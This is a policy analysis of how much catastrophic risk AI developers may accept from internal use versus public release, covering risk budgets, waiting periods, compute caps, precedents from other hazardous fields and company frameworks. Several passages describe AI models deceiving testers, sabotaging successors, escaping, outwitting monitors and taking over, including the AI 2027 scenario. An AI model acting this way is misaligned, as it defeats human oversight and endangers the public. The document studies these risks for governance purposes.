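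In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest, as an example, requiring a company to keep its existential risk below 1% per month, whatever the source. That limit is very loose, since a company running a 1% risk every month would have about an 11% chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a year. But a limit of this kind would give companies a reason to adopt a safer way of building AI together, even if it needed ten times as much computing power, because the safer method would lower the risk that counts against each of them. Lifland and colleagues think it would be ideal for independent assessors to enforce such a limit. They also warn that risk assessment is subjective, so an incompetent or malicious government could misuse it.

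People who favour a higher internal limit can object that the argument for an equal limit ignores benefits. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 per year in each setting, and a developer's internal safety research carries a risk of 2 in 10,000 but would lower the risk from other companies' models by 5 in 10,000. An equal limit would forbid the research and leave the public less safe. Supporters of an equal limit could instead apply it to the net effect, a reduction of 3 in 10,000. But the result would then depend on the developer's forecast of how much its own research will help, which is easy to exaggerate.

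The best objection from people who favour a lower internal limit is that an equal limit treats a risk people can see and campaign against the same as one a company has hidden. One solution is to keep the limit the same but require disclosure and independent review in both settings. This objection is weaker than the one about benefits, because a law can require a company to disclose a model but cannot make the company's forecasts reliable. Without such a law, though, the case for a lower limit on secret internal use remains.

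The equal-limit position is also ambiguous, because the risks from the two settings add up. If each setting had a limit of 0.0005 per year, a developer that both used a model internally and released it could create a total risk of about 0.001 per year. A potential victim has no reason to care how the developer classifies its activities, so the argument supports one limit on the combined risk better than it supports two equal limits.

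### How strict release rules can backfire

Separate limits can also mislead because the risk in one setting may depend on what happens in the other. *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026), a tentative essay on a blog of the AI Futures Project, argues that strict rules that apply only to release can widen the gap between the models a company uses and those the public can use. It recommends against delaying a release unless the company also slows development and internal use.

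The essay describes a loop in which a company uses a model internally to automate AI research, and the model helps build a more capable successor. The company then releases the successor. If the successor has the goal of taking over the world and is able to, it does. Otherwise, the company uses it for AI research and the loop begins again. A regulator who intervened only at the public release would probably be too late, even though the catastrophe happens afterward, because the successor's goals depend on the model that did the research. The same reasoning applies if the successor is loyal to a few people instead of having goals of its own.

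In the project's scenario *AI 2027*, for example, a model called Agent-4 fully automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor, Agent-5. By December, the leaders of the company and the government defer to Agent-5. One of its descendants kills humanity in 2030. Reviewing the 2030 model would help little, because the decisive mistake happened inside the company three years earlier.

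Delaying release also has drawbacks. The public has less time to understand a new capability and respond to it, and fewer people can use the model for safety research or to improve public debate and cooperation. According to the essay, giving access to a few selected partners probably would not provide most of these benefits. The essay also raises the concern that making developers legally liable for major harms could delay releases without affecting internal use, which it says does no direct harm. In the Hugging Face incident, however, models under internal test directly harmed an outside company.

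However, delaying a release does not by itself make internal use more dangerous, because the company would have used the model for research anyway. The delay adds risk only if an earlier release would have changed what happened inside the company, perhaps because outsiders found a fault or persuaded the government to intervene. Suppose four months of work on filters would cut a model's release risk from 0.0004 to 0.0001. If an earlier release would have led people to fix faults that add 0.0005 to the risk from the successor, the delay increases the total risk by 0.0002. If it would have prevented only 0.0001 of that risk, the delay reduces the total by 0.0002. A release limit of 0.0002 would require the delay in both cases.

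The essay concedes that a model would need to be more capable to take over from inside a company than after a public release. In theory, a regulator could therefore prevent a takeover by never allowing the release of a model that could carry one out. The essay argues that this is very unlikely to work. Such a model might appear safe in tests or outmanoeuvre the people trying to hold it back. It would also be so useful that competition between companies or countries would create pressure to release it. It might escape, or someone might steal and release its weights. A model could also deceive the people reviewing its internal use, but an earlier and less capable model would probably be easier to catch.

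Delay looks better if the main danger is misuse. *Beware delaying public deployment* judged in mid-2026 that the risk of catastrophic misuse from the best models was still quite low. For more dangerous models, it expects delay to reduce misuse in the near term, have an unclear effect in the medium term, and probably increase misuse in the long term. Gradual releases let society learn what models can do and give more defenders access to them, whereas a release after a long delay could suddenly increase what attackers can do. The best policy may vary by threat. Biological attacks are probably harder to defend against than cyberattacks, but refusing to help with them hinders defenders less.

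Faster AI research is plausibly the greatest drawback of public release, according to the essay. Competitors could use a released model in their own research or train their models on its outputs. This would bring dangerous capabilities sooner and shrink the lead that the top developer might have used to proceed more carefully. A developer could partly prevent this by making the public version refuse to help with advanced AI research. The essay's guess is that the benefits of release still outweigh the drawbacks.

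In a footnote, the essay suggests that companies reverse the usual order and release a model that could fully or almost fully automate AI research before using it for that research themselves. The essay accepts that internal use can help a company judge whether a model is aligned, but favors learning this from less consequential work.

Patel, whose proposed 90-day rule would impose the same order, argues that a model too dangerous for the public is also too dangerous to build its successor. On this view, before a company lets a model do AI research, it must solve every problem that it would have to solve for a public release. This is fairly convincing for misalignment, because monitors that cannot catch a model helping a customer build a weapon may also miss agents corrupting the training data. It is less convincing for misuse. A well-aligned model with expert knowledge of viruses might be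 safe with 50 vetted researchers but dangerous with 100 million strangers if the filters for the public version are not yet reliable.

Patel also expects the gap between internal and public models to widen if no rule prevents it. Filters, interfaces, legal checks and agreements with cloud providers take time, and none helps a company build its next model. Even if the delay stays the same, faster research widens the gap. A three-month delay leaves the public 15 points behind on a test if models improve by 5 points a month, and 60 points behind if they improve by 20.

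A pause in releases could widen the gap further. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models while its safety and security measures catch up. The company had also postponed the full internal use of one model, so the effect on the gap depends on whether internal use or public release resumes first.

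### Dividing a risk budget

Even with a single limit on combined risk, the developer or regulator has to divide the allowed risk between internal use and public release. Let R be the total yearly probability of catastrophe that society accepts. If r_internal is the amount allotted to internal use and r_public is the amount allotted to public release, then r_internal + r_public = R.

If society wants the greatest total benefit from the risk budget, one more unit of risk should bring the same extra benefit in both settings. If it would bring more in internal use, the developer could raise the total benefit without raising the total risk by moving a little of the budget there from public release. It could continue until the extra benefits were equal.

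For example, suppose internal use produces a benefit of 2√r_internal and public release produces √r_public, measured in the same unit. The square roots represent diminishing returns, because a sensible developer starts with the uses that bring the most benefit for the least risk. With these formulas, accepting four times as much risk only doubles the benefit.

The extra benefit per unit of risk is the derivative, which is 1/√r_internal for internal use and 1/(2√r_public) for public release. Setting these equal gives √r_internal = 2√r_public, so r_internal = 4r_public. With R = 0.001, internal use gets 0.0008 and public release gets 0.0002.

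At that point, the total benefit is about 0.0707 units. Splitting the budget equally would give 0.0671, about 5% less. In this example, a regulator who could not measure the benefits well would lose little by giving each setting half.

The calculation gives benefits the same weight whoever receives them. Society might not want to count any benefits of internal use that the developer keeps for itself. If only a share s of the internal benefit reaches the public, the benefit to count is 2s√r_internal, and the same method gives r_internal = 4s²r_public.

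| Share of internal benefit that reaches the public | Budget for internal use | Budget for public release |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 0.0008 | 0.0002 |
| 50% | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| 25% | 0.0002 | 0.0008 |
| 0% | 0 | 0.0010 |

If three-quarters of the internal benefit stays with the developer, the original split reverses. If all of it does, only the benefits of public release count, so public release gets the whole budget. In practice, the developer would still need some of the budget for internal testing, because it cannot safely release a model it has never run.

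The sum r_internal + r_public is also correct only if neither risk affects the other. Internal use can make a later public release riskier, for example if a misaligned model sabotages its successor. Suppose every 0.0001 of immediate risk from internal use adds another 0.0001 to the risk from later releases. A developer that used the 0.0008 and 0.0002 split would then create a total risk of 0.0008 + 0.0002 + 0.0008 = 0.0018, almost twice the budget.

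Each unit of internal risk now uses two units of the budget, so the constraint becomes 2r_internal + r_public = R. Internal use should therefore bring twice as much extra benefit per unit of immediate risk as public release does. The best division is about 0.00033 each for immediate risk from internal use, inherited risk, and new risk from public release. Internal use accounts for two-thirds of the total, although half of its share would appear only after a release.

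With separate limits, a developer might discover the inherited risk when assessing the successor and then add customer filters that would do nothing about the sabotage. Internal use can also make later releases safer, because employees find and fix faults. In that case, adding the two risks would overstate the total.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) addresses a similar problem with an economic model in which a regulator minimises the risk of catastrophe rather than maximising benefits within a risk budget. The regulator also limits how much service customers lose and how long any new capability can be delayed. The developer divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capability research, so it can expand safety research by taking computing power from either of the other two.

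Gan finds that shifting resources from customers to safety, mostly early on, could reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%. The best rule tested that also cut capability research lowered the probability by at most one more percentage point. This suggests that giving customers less might sometimes make the public safer, as long as the developer uses the freed resources for safety. The starting probabilities are assumptions, so the results do not show how dangerous AI development is.

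### Waiting periods

A waiting period limits how soon a developer can use a new model, but it sets no limit on the probability of catastrophe. People can apply it without agreeing on a risk estimate, but it delays a model with a 1 in a million chance of catastrophe as long as one with a 1 in 100 chance.

Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days for frontier models with significantly greater capabilities, and an expert agency could lengthen it substantially. He compares the wait to a control rod that keeps the automation of AI research from accelerating out of control. Anthropic's own wait is shorter, at 14 days, which The Straits Times attributes to competitive and investor pressure.

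*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (Wang, 2026) proposes a wait of 10 days, which might rise to 90. During the wait, the developer could use the model internally only for safety testing. The wait would start when the developer sent an auditor a hash of the model, a short fingerprint that identifies the exact weights. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one named version to deal with a specific incident, such as an attack by another model.

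To keep developers from avoiding the wait by making many small upgrades, Wang's rule would compare each model with the last one that completed its wait. Five upgrades that were each too small to trigger the rule could still trigger it together. The rule would let training continue during the wait, because Wang worries that stopping it would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing and would let improved algorithms accumulate for a later burst of progress.

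| Proposal | Length of wait | What the developer cannot do during it |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, for legislation | 60 to 90 days at first | Use the model to improve future models' capabilities |
| Anthropic's experiment | 14 days | Use the model to improve future models' capabilities |
| Wang | 10 days, possibly rising to 90 | Use the model internally, except for safety testing |
| Patel | At least 90 days of public use | Use the model to build its successor |
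| Lifland and colleagues | Perhaps 9 months after training | Use the model for AI research |

A wait reduces risk only if people use the time well. Suppose testers take 30 days on average to find a serious fault, with the same chance of finding it each day. They would have about a 28% chance of finding it within 10 days, 37% within 14, 86% within 60 and 95% within 90. These chances would all be lower if the model hid the fault from testers. Wang suggests that waits may have to get longer as models improve, because problems with memory, long tasks or large groups of agents take more time to appear.

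Only a rule like Patel's would make a company release a model before using it for research. With a 14-day wait, a company that normally keeps a model internal for three months could still use it for research for the rest of that time and then release it. The wait would slightly reduce the company's head start.

#### How much time the waits would gain

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress to estimate how much the waits would delay superintelligence. It estimates a delay of 126 days for a 60-day wait and 37 days for a 14-day wait. The delays are short because research continues with the best AI model that has already completed its wait, which is only slightly worse than the new one. If using the older model made research 10% slower, a company would lose only 1.4 days of progress during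 a 14-day wait, though these losses add up over many models. Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain an extra year or two, but Gould and Bostock conclude that the current proposals would not.

Lifland's estimates are similar. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months, and a 14-day wait would delay it by about 4 weeks. The two analyses are not independent, because both rely on the AI Futures Project's modelling. Lifland's figures for the longer wait assume the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous.

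The model is sensitive to assumptions that are hard to check. In *AI Takeoff*, Bodkin (2026) built a variant in which AI improves much more slowly at judging whether a promising research result will be useful in the real world. This moved the arrival of AI that outperforms top experts from June 2027 to February 2029, a 20-month shift that is about five times the delay Gould and Bostock estimated for a 60-day wait. The estimated delay could be more reliable than the arrival date, since an error may affect the forecasts with and without a wait in the same way. But the delay also depends on how much a better model speeds up research, which Bodkin's variant also changes.

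Häggström reaches a similar conclusion without a detailed model. If six more generations of Claude remain before Anthropic loses control, and research stops completely during each 14-day wait, the company gains only 84 days. Häggström considers both assumptions optimistic. He also criticizes Anthropic for not adopting the longer wait unless its competitors do, arguing that a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so. Lifland also wants a longer wait, but sees some value in the 14-day version as practice.

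Restricting computing power might gain more time. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that capping capability research at 15% of computing power from January 2027 would delay an extremely rapid acceleration of AI progress by a year. They think this would probably still not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so governments should use the year to agree on something more durable. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (2026) rate caps as about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. Ideally, they would use both, because a cap slows progress immediately and a waiting period has longer-term benefits.

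Both kinds of rule need someone to check what a company's computers are doing. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that a delay to internal use can't be enforced without audited reports on computing power, because a company could run the new model on unmonitored computers. Wang's hash would prove that a particular set of weights existed when the wait began, but an auditor would need other evidence to know whether the company used them for research during the wait.

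## Limits set for insiders and the public in other hazardous fields

Regulators of factories, nuclear plants and rockets often allow people inside an organisation to face more risk than people outside it. These limits mostly concern the risk that insiders run themselves, whereas a catastrophe caused by an internal AI model would mainly harm outsiders. The limits therefore seem a weak precedent for tolerating more risk from internal AI use.

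### Workers and neighbours

*Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), by the British safety regulator HSE, puts the highest tolerable risk of death at 1 in 1,000 per year for workers and 1 in 10,000 per year for members of the public who have to bear a risk for the good of society. HSE treats both figures as guidelines, and it does not intend to change the principles behind them (HSE, 2025).

The tenfold difference between workers and the public exists only at the upper limit. HSE considers a risk of 1 in a million per year very low for both, and it usually asks for no further reduction below that level. Few industries come near the upper limit. In 1999/2000, about 1 in 13,000 workers in farming, forestry and related trades died at work, and about 1 in 21,000 in construction.

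A chemical plant cannot use the higher risk limit for its workers to justify endangering its neighbours. Even if all its employees accepted a 1 in 1,000 risk for higher pay, the limit for someone living across the road would still be 1 in 10,000.

Radiation limits are also higher for workers than for the public. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) is a charity whose advice underlies most national rules on radiation. ICRPaedia's *Dose limits* gives the ICRP's limit for workers as 20 millisieverts a year, averaged over five years, with no single year above 50. A millisievert is a unit of radiation dose that reflects the harm to the body. The limit for the public is 1 millisievert a year. *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* kept the existing limits but revised the rest of the system.

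According to the Health Physics Society, the International Commission on Radiological Protection considered a lifetime dose of about 1,000 millisieverts tolerable for a worker, or 20 a year for 50 years. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation equates 1 millisievert a year with an annual risk of death of about 1 in 20,000. At that rate, 20 millisieverts a year would carry an annual risk of 1 in 1,000, which matches the Health and Safety Executive's upper limit for workers.

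The exceptions also depend on who receives the dose and what that person has agreed to. Once a worker declares a pregnancy, the embryo should receive no more than about 1 millisievert during the rest of the pregnancy, the same as the yearly limit for the public. Informed volunteers can exceed the normal limits to save lives or prevent a catastrophe. The limits do not apply to patients, because they benefit from the radiation they receive in a scan or cancer treatment.

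An AI company could use these rules to justify letting its employees accept a risk to themselves, but not to justify a higher probability of an epidemic, since almost none of the victims would be employees who had consented.

### Accidents that reach beyond the site

Nuclear regulators also set limits for accidents, which are closer to the catastrophes that AI might cause. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014) sets the same upper target for people on and off the site, a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of dying in a radiation accident. ONR made the on-site target stricter than HSE's limit for workers because most of the risk to people on the site already comes from routine radiation. In July, ONR (2026) proposed merging the two targets into one indicator. It also plans to update its risk framework after a government panel reports on how much nuclear risk is tolerable,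 so the figures may change.

ONR's upper target for accidents that kill 100 people or more is 1 in 100,000 per year for the whole site. The target counts deaths both on and off the site, including cancer deaths over the following 100 years. This is a precedent for a single limit on the probability of a large accident that covers both insiders and the public. However, the target counts only deaths in the United Kingdom, and that restriction would make little sense for an AI model that could harm people anywhere.

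For major industrial sites, HSE similarly considers an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. If the tolerated frequency halves when the number of deaths doubles, HSE would allow 1 in 10,000 per year for 100 deaths, ten times the frequency ONR allows. Regulators therefore differ even within one country, so an AI regulator has no single limit to copy.

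#### Temporary increases in risk

ONR's rules on temporary risk are the closest precedent for a looser internal limit. An operator may have to raise the risk for a short time to make a site safer in the long run. The draft revision of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* gives the example of cutting through a containment barrier to remove radioactive waste.

ONR requires the operator to keep any period of higher risk as short as reasonably practicable, monitor the state of the facility, and have a way to reverse the operation or otherwise recover control. The operator should avoid any period in which the risk would exceed an upper target if it continued indefinitely, except in special circumstances, which it must justify in advance. The justification cannot rest on the short duration alone.

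Suppose an AI developer uses a new model internally for about five weeks, a tenth of a year, at a risk equivalent to 1 in 1,000 per year. Averaged over the year, the risk is 1 in 10,000, but under rules like ONR's the developer could not rely on that average. It would have to show that the work made later models safer, that the developer could not reasonably reduce the risk further, and that it could regain control if something went wrong. Searching for faults in a model before its release might qualify, but using the model to get ahead of a competitor would not.

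#### Several operators near each other

Radiation rules also cover cases where several organisations endanger the same people. The public limit of 1 millisievert applies to the combined dose from all regulated sources. British guidance advises keeping the dose from any single source below 0.3 millisieverts, so that people who live near several sites stay within the limit. Inside a site, operators often give each facility a quota and compare the sum with the site's target.

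A catastrophe from any developer's AI model could reach the whole world, so all developers put the same people at risk. A regulator could likewise give each developer a share of one risk budget, covering both internal use and public release. The radiation rules are easier to enforce because inspectors can measure the dose at the site boundary.

### Test flights and rocket launches

Developers must use a prototype aircraft, like an internal AI model, to find out whether it is safe. Aviation regulators accept that prototypes are less reliable than airliners, but they keep the prototypes away from people.

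For airliners, American and European guidance requires each possible catastrophic failure to have a probability of about 1 in a billion or less per flight-hour. According to the European guidance, AMC 25.1309, airliners historically had about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed at most one serious accident from system failures per 10 million flight-hours. They arbitrarily assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the total equally among them, which gave the limit of 1 in a billion for each.

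The billion-to-one standard therefore applies to each type of failure, not to the whole aircraft. It is a risk budget based on experience. An AI developer that quoted it as the accepted risk of flying would understate that risk by a factor of at least 100.

Experimental aircraft do not have to meet this standard. Instead, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires test flights to take place over open water or sparsely populated areas with light air traffic. Experimental aircraft cannot carry paying passengers, and the pilot must tell anyone on board that the aircraft is experimental.

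These restrictions can keep the risk to outsiders the same even when the risk to the crew is far higher. Suppose a prototype has a 1 in 10,000 chance of crashing per flight-hour, but flies over a desert where only 1 crash in 10,000 would kill someone on the ground. The risk of such a death is 1 in 100 million per flight-hour. A hypothetical airliner with a 1 in 10 million chance of crashing per flight-hour is 1,000 times less likely to crash, but it poses the same risk to people below if 1 in 10 of its crashes would kill someone on the ground.

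An AI model on an isolated computer is like a prototype aircraft flown over a desert, because isolation helps keep its failures from reaching other people. Much of that protection disappears if the developer connects the model to the internet or lets it edit the code that will train a public model. The comparison with aviation rules therefore supports accepting less reliable models for internal use only where the developer can contain their failures.

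#### The limit on expected casualties

The FAA limits the expected number of casualties from a commercial rocket launch, meaning the average number of deaths and serious injuries the launch would cause if it were repeated many times. For the public on the ground, the limit is 1 in 10,000 per launch for everyone together and 1 in a million for any individual. A launch that put 100 people at the individual limit would reach the collective limit.

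The FAA sets looser limits for people who work at neighbouring launch sites, at 2 in 10,000 for the group and 1 in 100,000 for each person. These people work in the same hazardous business but not for the company that is launching, and the higher limits let them keep working instead of evacuating for every launch. This is a precedent for accepting more risk to informed people who are not the operator's own staff. The individual limit is ten times the public's, but the collective limit is only twice the public's. Under that collective limit, at most 20 neighbouring workers could face the maximum individual risk at once.

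People on board a commercial spacecraft face much greater danger. US law largely relies on their informed consent, and the company must tell them that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe. Their consent does not raise the limit on risk to people on the ground.

The FAA's casualty limit applies to each launch, so the yearly risk can grow with the number of launches, just as it can grow with the number of approvals under a limit per model approval. Expected casualties are also a poor measure of the risk of global catastrophe. A 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring one person just meets the collective limit, but so does a 1 in 80 trillion chance of killing all 8 billion people, and nobody could show that an AI model's risk of doing so was that low.

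### Closed experiments with possible global harm

Stix and colleagues looked at several industries for lessons about internal AI use, including reactor research and experimental aircraft. They concentrated on biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides, which they considered most similar to AI in how quickly and widely harm can spread and how irreversible it can be. They found recurring requirements in these fields to assess risks, share safety information with selected parties, and restrict access within the organisation.

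#### Potential pandemic pathogens

Research on potential pandemic pathogens resembles internal AI use. Only a few trained people handle the microbes and the public never receives them, but one infected worker could start a pandemic. In 2012, a team led by the virologist Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam published experiments that altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which are a common stand-in for people in flu research.

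Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, estimated the danger of laboratory work with potential pandemic viruses. American records of work with dangerous microbes suggested about a 0.2% chance per year that someone in a high-containment laboratory would become infected. Models of how flu spreads gave a 5% to 60% chance that one infection would spread widely. Multiplying the two gives each laboratory a roughly 0.01% to 0.1% chance per year of causing a pandemic. They estimated that each year of this work in one laboratory would cause an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths.

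Fouchier (2015) replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* with an estimate of less than one such event in 33 billion years. That is at least 3 million times lower than the bottom of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range.

The two sides disagreed mainly about which past accidents were relevant and how much safeguards reduced the risk. Fouchier objected that none of the infections in the American records involved viruses, and that an average for many laboratories did not apply to the one in Rotterdam. Its staff worked with extra containment equipment and special training, and had access to vaccines, antiviral drugs and quarantine. He lowered the estimated risk to reflect these protections.

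Each protection probably helps, but multiplying their effects can greatly overstate the total protection. If five safeguards each fail one time in ten, and fail independently, all five will fail together once in 100,000 times. But a worker who does not realise that a sample contains the dangerous virus may skip the special equipment, and nobody will think of quarantine. If such a mistake happens once in 1,000 times and defeats all five safeguards, they will all fail about 100 times as often as the multiplication suggests.

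Lipsitch and Inglesby's method has weaknesses too. They based their infection rate on a few cases, and an average can overstate the risk at an unusually careful laboratory. Their estimate is still more convincing as a starting point because it relies on actual accidents, including some at laboratories whose managers presumably also trusted their safeguards. No amount of experience could confirm a rate of once in 33 billion years, which is more than twice the age of the universe.

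The choice of limit would hardly have affected this dispute. Under ONR's target of 1 in 100,000 per year for 100 or more deaths, the research would have failed on Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate, which put the risk at 10 to 100 times the target, and passed on Fouchier's, which put it at less than 1/300,000 of the target. Loosening the limit tenfold because the work was closed to the public would have changed the result only at the very bottom of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range. Estimates of the risk from internal AI use could differ just as widely.

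The US government paused new funding for some of this research in October 2014. It lifted the pause in 2017, after adopting a process for weighing risks and benefits case by case rather than setting a numerical limit. Although few people worked in the laboratories, the government did not leave the decision to the researchers alone.

#### Particle colliders

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State in 2000, some people worried that it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists answered partly by pointing out that cosmic rays have produced similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. From such evidence, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz calculated that the chance of a catastrophe was below 2 in 100 million.

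Kent (2004), in *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes*, objected that this bound was much less reassuring than it sounded. With 6 billion people alive at the time, a probability of 2 in 100 million is equivalent to 120 expected deaths, and few people would approve a physics experiment that they expected to kill that many bystanders. The most cautious bound from another group of physicists, Busza, Jaffe, Sandweiss and Wilczek, allowed up to 60,000 expected deaths.

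These were upper bounds, not best estimates. Busza and colleagues also had theoretical reasons to think a catastrophe was impossible, and Kent acknowledged that their case did not rest on the bounds alone. The criticism applies to anyone who treated the bounds as sufficient. It would apply equally to an AI developer that called a 1 in 10 million chance of human extinction negligible, because with 8 billion people alive that is 800 expected deaths, not counting future generations.

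The chance of an error in the reasoning behind a very small risk bound may also be much larger than the bound itself. The cosmic-ray argument is based on collisions that have occurred naturally an enormous number of times, but there is no comparable natural evidence for advanced AI.

#### The first atomic bomb

The best-known numerical limit on the risk of a global catastrophe comes from a reported conversation and may never have existed. During the Second World War, American physicists considered whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. In a 1959 magazine article, the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with Arthur Compton, a physicist who had helped to lead the bomb project. According to Buck, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, but the calculated chance was slightly lower.

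The three-in-a-million figure comes from a secondhand account more than a decade after the war. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, later denied that there had been any such probability, because the calculations showed that ignition was impossible. A 1946 report by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller likewise gives physical reasons why the reaction would not sustain itself, rather than a calculated probability.

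Even if Buck's account is accurate and scientists did use this limit, it is a poor precedent, because their using it doesn't show that it was reasonable. About 2.3 billion people were alive, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounted to about 7,000 expected deaths. A few people would have accepted this risk in secret, during a war, on behalf of everyone else.

### What transfers to AI

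The distinction between risk to insiders and risk to outsiders applies to AI. If an internal agent might damage only the company's own work, its managers can reasonably accept more risk than a customer would. Worker limits and test flights do not support a looser internal limit for a catastrophe that would kill people elsewhere. ONR's exception for temporary risk offers some support, but only for work that will make people safer later.

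The numerical limits transfer to AI much less well. HSE can count deaths on farms and building sites, and aviation regulators could base their standard on millions of flight-hours. AI developers have records of smaller failures, such as agents breaking out of test environments, but no record of catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. They also change their models every few months, so a safe year with one model is weak evidence about the next. Developers could learn more from the smaller failures by sharing reports of them, as airlines do with near misses.

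AI models are also harder to contain physically than aircraft or radiation. An aircraft that crashes in a desert stays there, and concrete can block radiation, but a model can run on any suitable computer, and someone who steals its weights can copy them across the world in hours. A developer can isolate the computers it uses for dangerous tests, but much of the value of internal use comes from connecting the model to real code and data, and more useful connections leave the model less isolated.

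The limits in other fields also depend on who sets and enforces them. HSE based its 1 in 5,000 criterion on a study of the industrial sites at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed the findings, and ministers judged the risk remaining after improvements to be just tolerable. Nuclear inspectors assess an operator's safety case against targets the operator did not choose. An AI developer that borrows the 1 in 5,000 figure but estimates and judges its own risk leaves out the external limits and assessment, which matter more than the figure. Governments could set limits for AI and have inspectors assess developers against them without waiting for better risk estimates.

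The greatest difference between AI and other hazardous fields may be that some sources of AI risk can adapt to the safeguards. A misaligned model, for example, might wait until no one is monitoring it. Engineers can often multiply the failure rates of separate safety systems because their faults are independent. If two monitors each miss 1 in 1,000 random errors, together they might miss 1 in a million. But a model that has learned what both monitors overlook could get past them every time. Thieves and saboteurs can also adapt, so nuclear regulators usually treat theft and sabotage separately from accidents and require operators to defend against attackers with specified skills and resources. A comparable rule for AI would require developers to test their safeguards against people and models that are trying to defeat them.

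## What companies' frameworks, laws and release decisions accept

The leading AI companies describe how much risk they will accept in words rather than numbers, and the main laws on frontier AI let them choose the level. Nuclear and aviation regulators, by contrast, publish numerical limits on the risk of catastrophic accidents. Company rules and laws increasingly cover internal use of AI models, but they often require different safeguards or less public disclosure for it than for a public release.

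### Standards in words

For models that could sabotage their developer's work, Anthropic recommends that the developer make "a strong argument" that the models will not make a later global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely. For biological and chemical weapons, the argument has to show that access to the developer's products or stolen weights will not make people "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. Neither standard includes a probability, so two readers could apply the sabotage standard differently, with one accepting an argument that left a 1 in 100 chance of sabotage and the other insisting on 1 in 100,000.

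These are recommendations for the whole industry, not commitments. Anthropic does commit to publishing Risk Reports, which assess the absolute risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. In describing the latest major version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that these reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but the policy does not list a probability among their required contents. The procedure also sets no upper limit on risk like the one British regulators set for industrial hazards, so a large enough benefit could in principle justify a very large risk.

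OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A group of company leaders judges whether the safeguards are sufficient and advises OpenAI's leadership, which decides. ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the framework's attention to misaligned models in internal use but criticised it for generally not specifying how much assurance the safeguards must provide, and concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment".

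OpenAI has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for complying with Californian and European rules. It covers much smaller disasters, including incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It requires the remaining risk to be within "acceptable levels", with a safety margin. OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It therefore has some of the information it would need to apply a numerical limit, but it does not publish one.

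Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta assesses whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a scenario that could end in catastrophe. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) relies on safety cases showing that the developer has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Like the other frameworks, it does not specify an acceptable probability.

The companies are more willing to use numbers for capabilities than for acceptable risk. One of OpenAI's thresholds for self-improving AI is a model that produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. One of Anthropic's is a doubling of the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to automated research. A company can check these thresholds against its own records, at least roughly, but they are not risk limits.

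### When the standards apply to internal use

OpenAI's framework has two main capability levels, High and Critical. A model rated High for biological weapons must have strong safeguards against misuse before external deployment, but not before employees use it. It does need strong security during development. A model rated High for cyberattacks also needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. At the Critical level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

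OpenAI's rules for the High level therefore match safeguards to the ways a model could cause harm. Employees are unlikely to build a biological weapon, so OpenAI asks for fewer protections against misuse by them. But a model that is good at hacking might attack the company's own systems, so OpenAI requires protection against that before widespread internal use. These rules could be consistent with a single risk limit for internal use and public release.

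In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI was supposed to halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had paused work on Astra and concluded that the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. It then planned stronger safeguards for the model's release. A Critical rating therefore does not permanently bar internal use or release, and how much risk OpenAI accepts depends on which safeguards it considers adequate.

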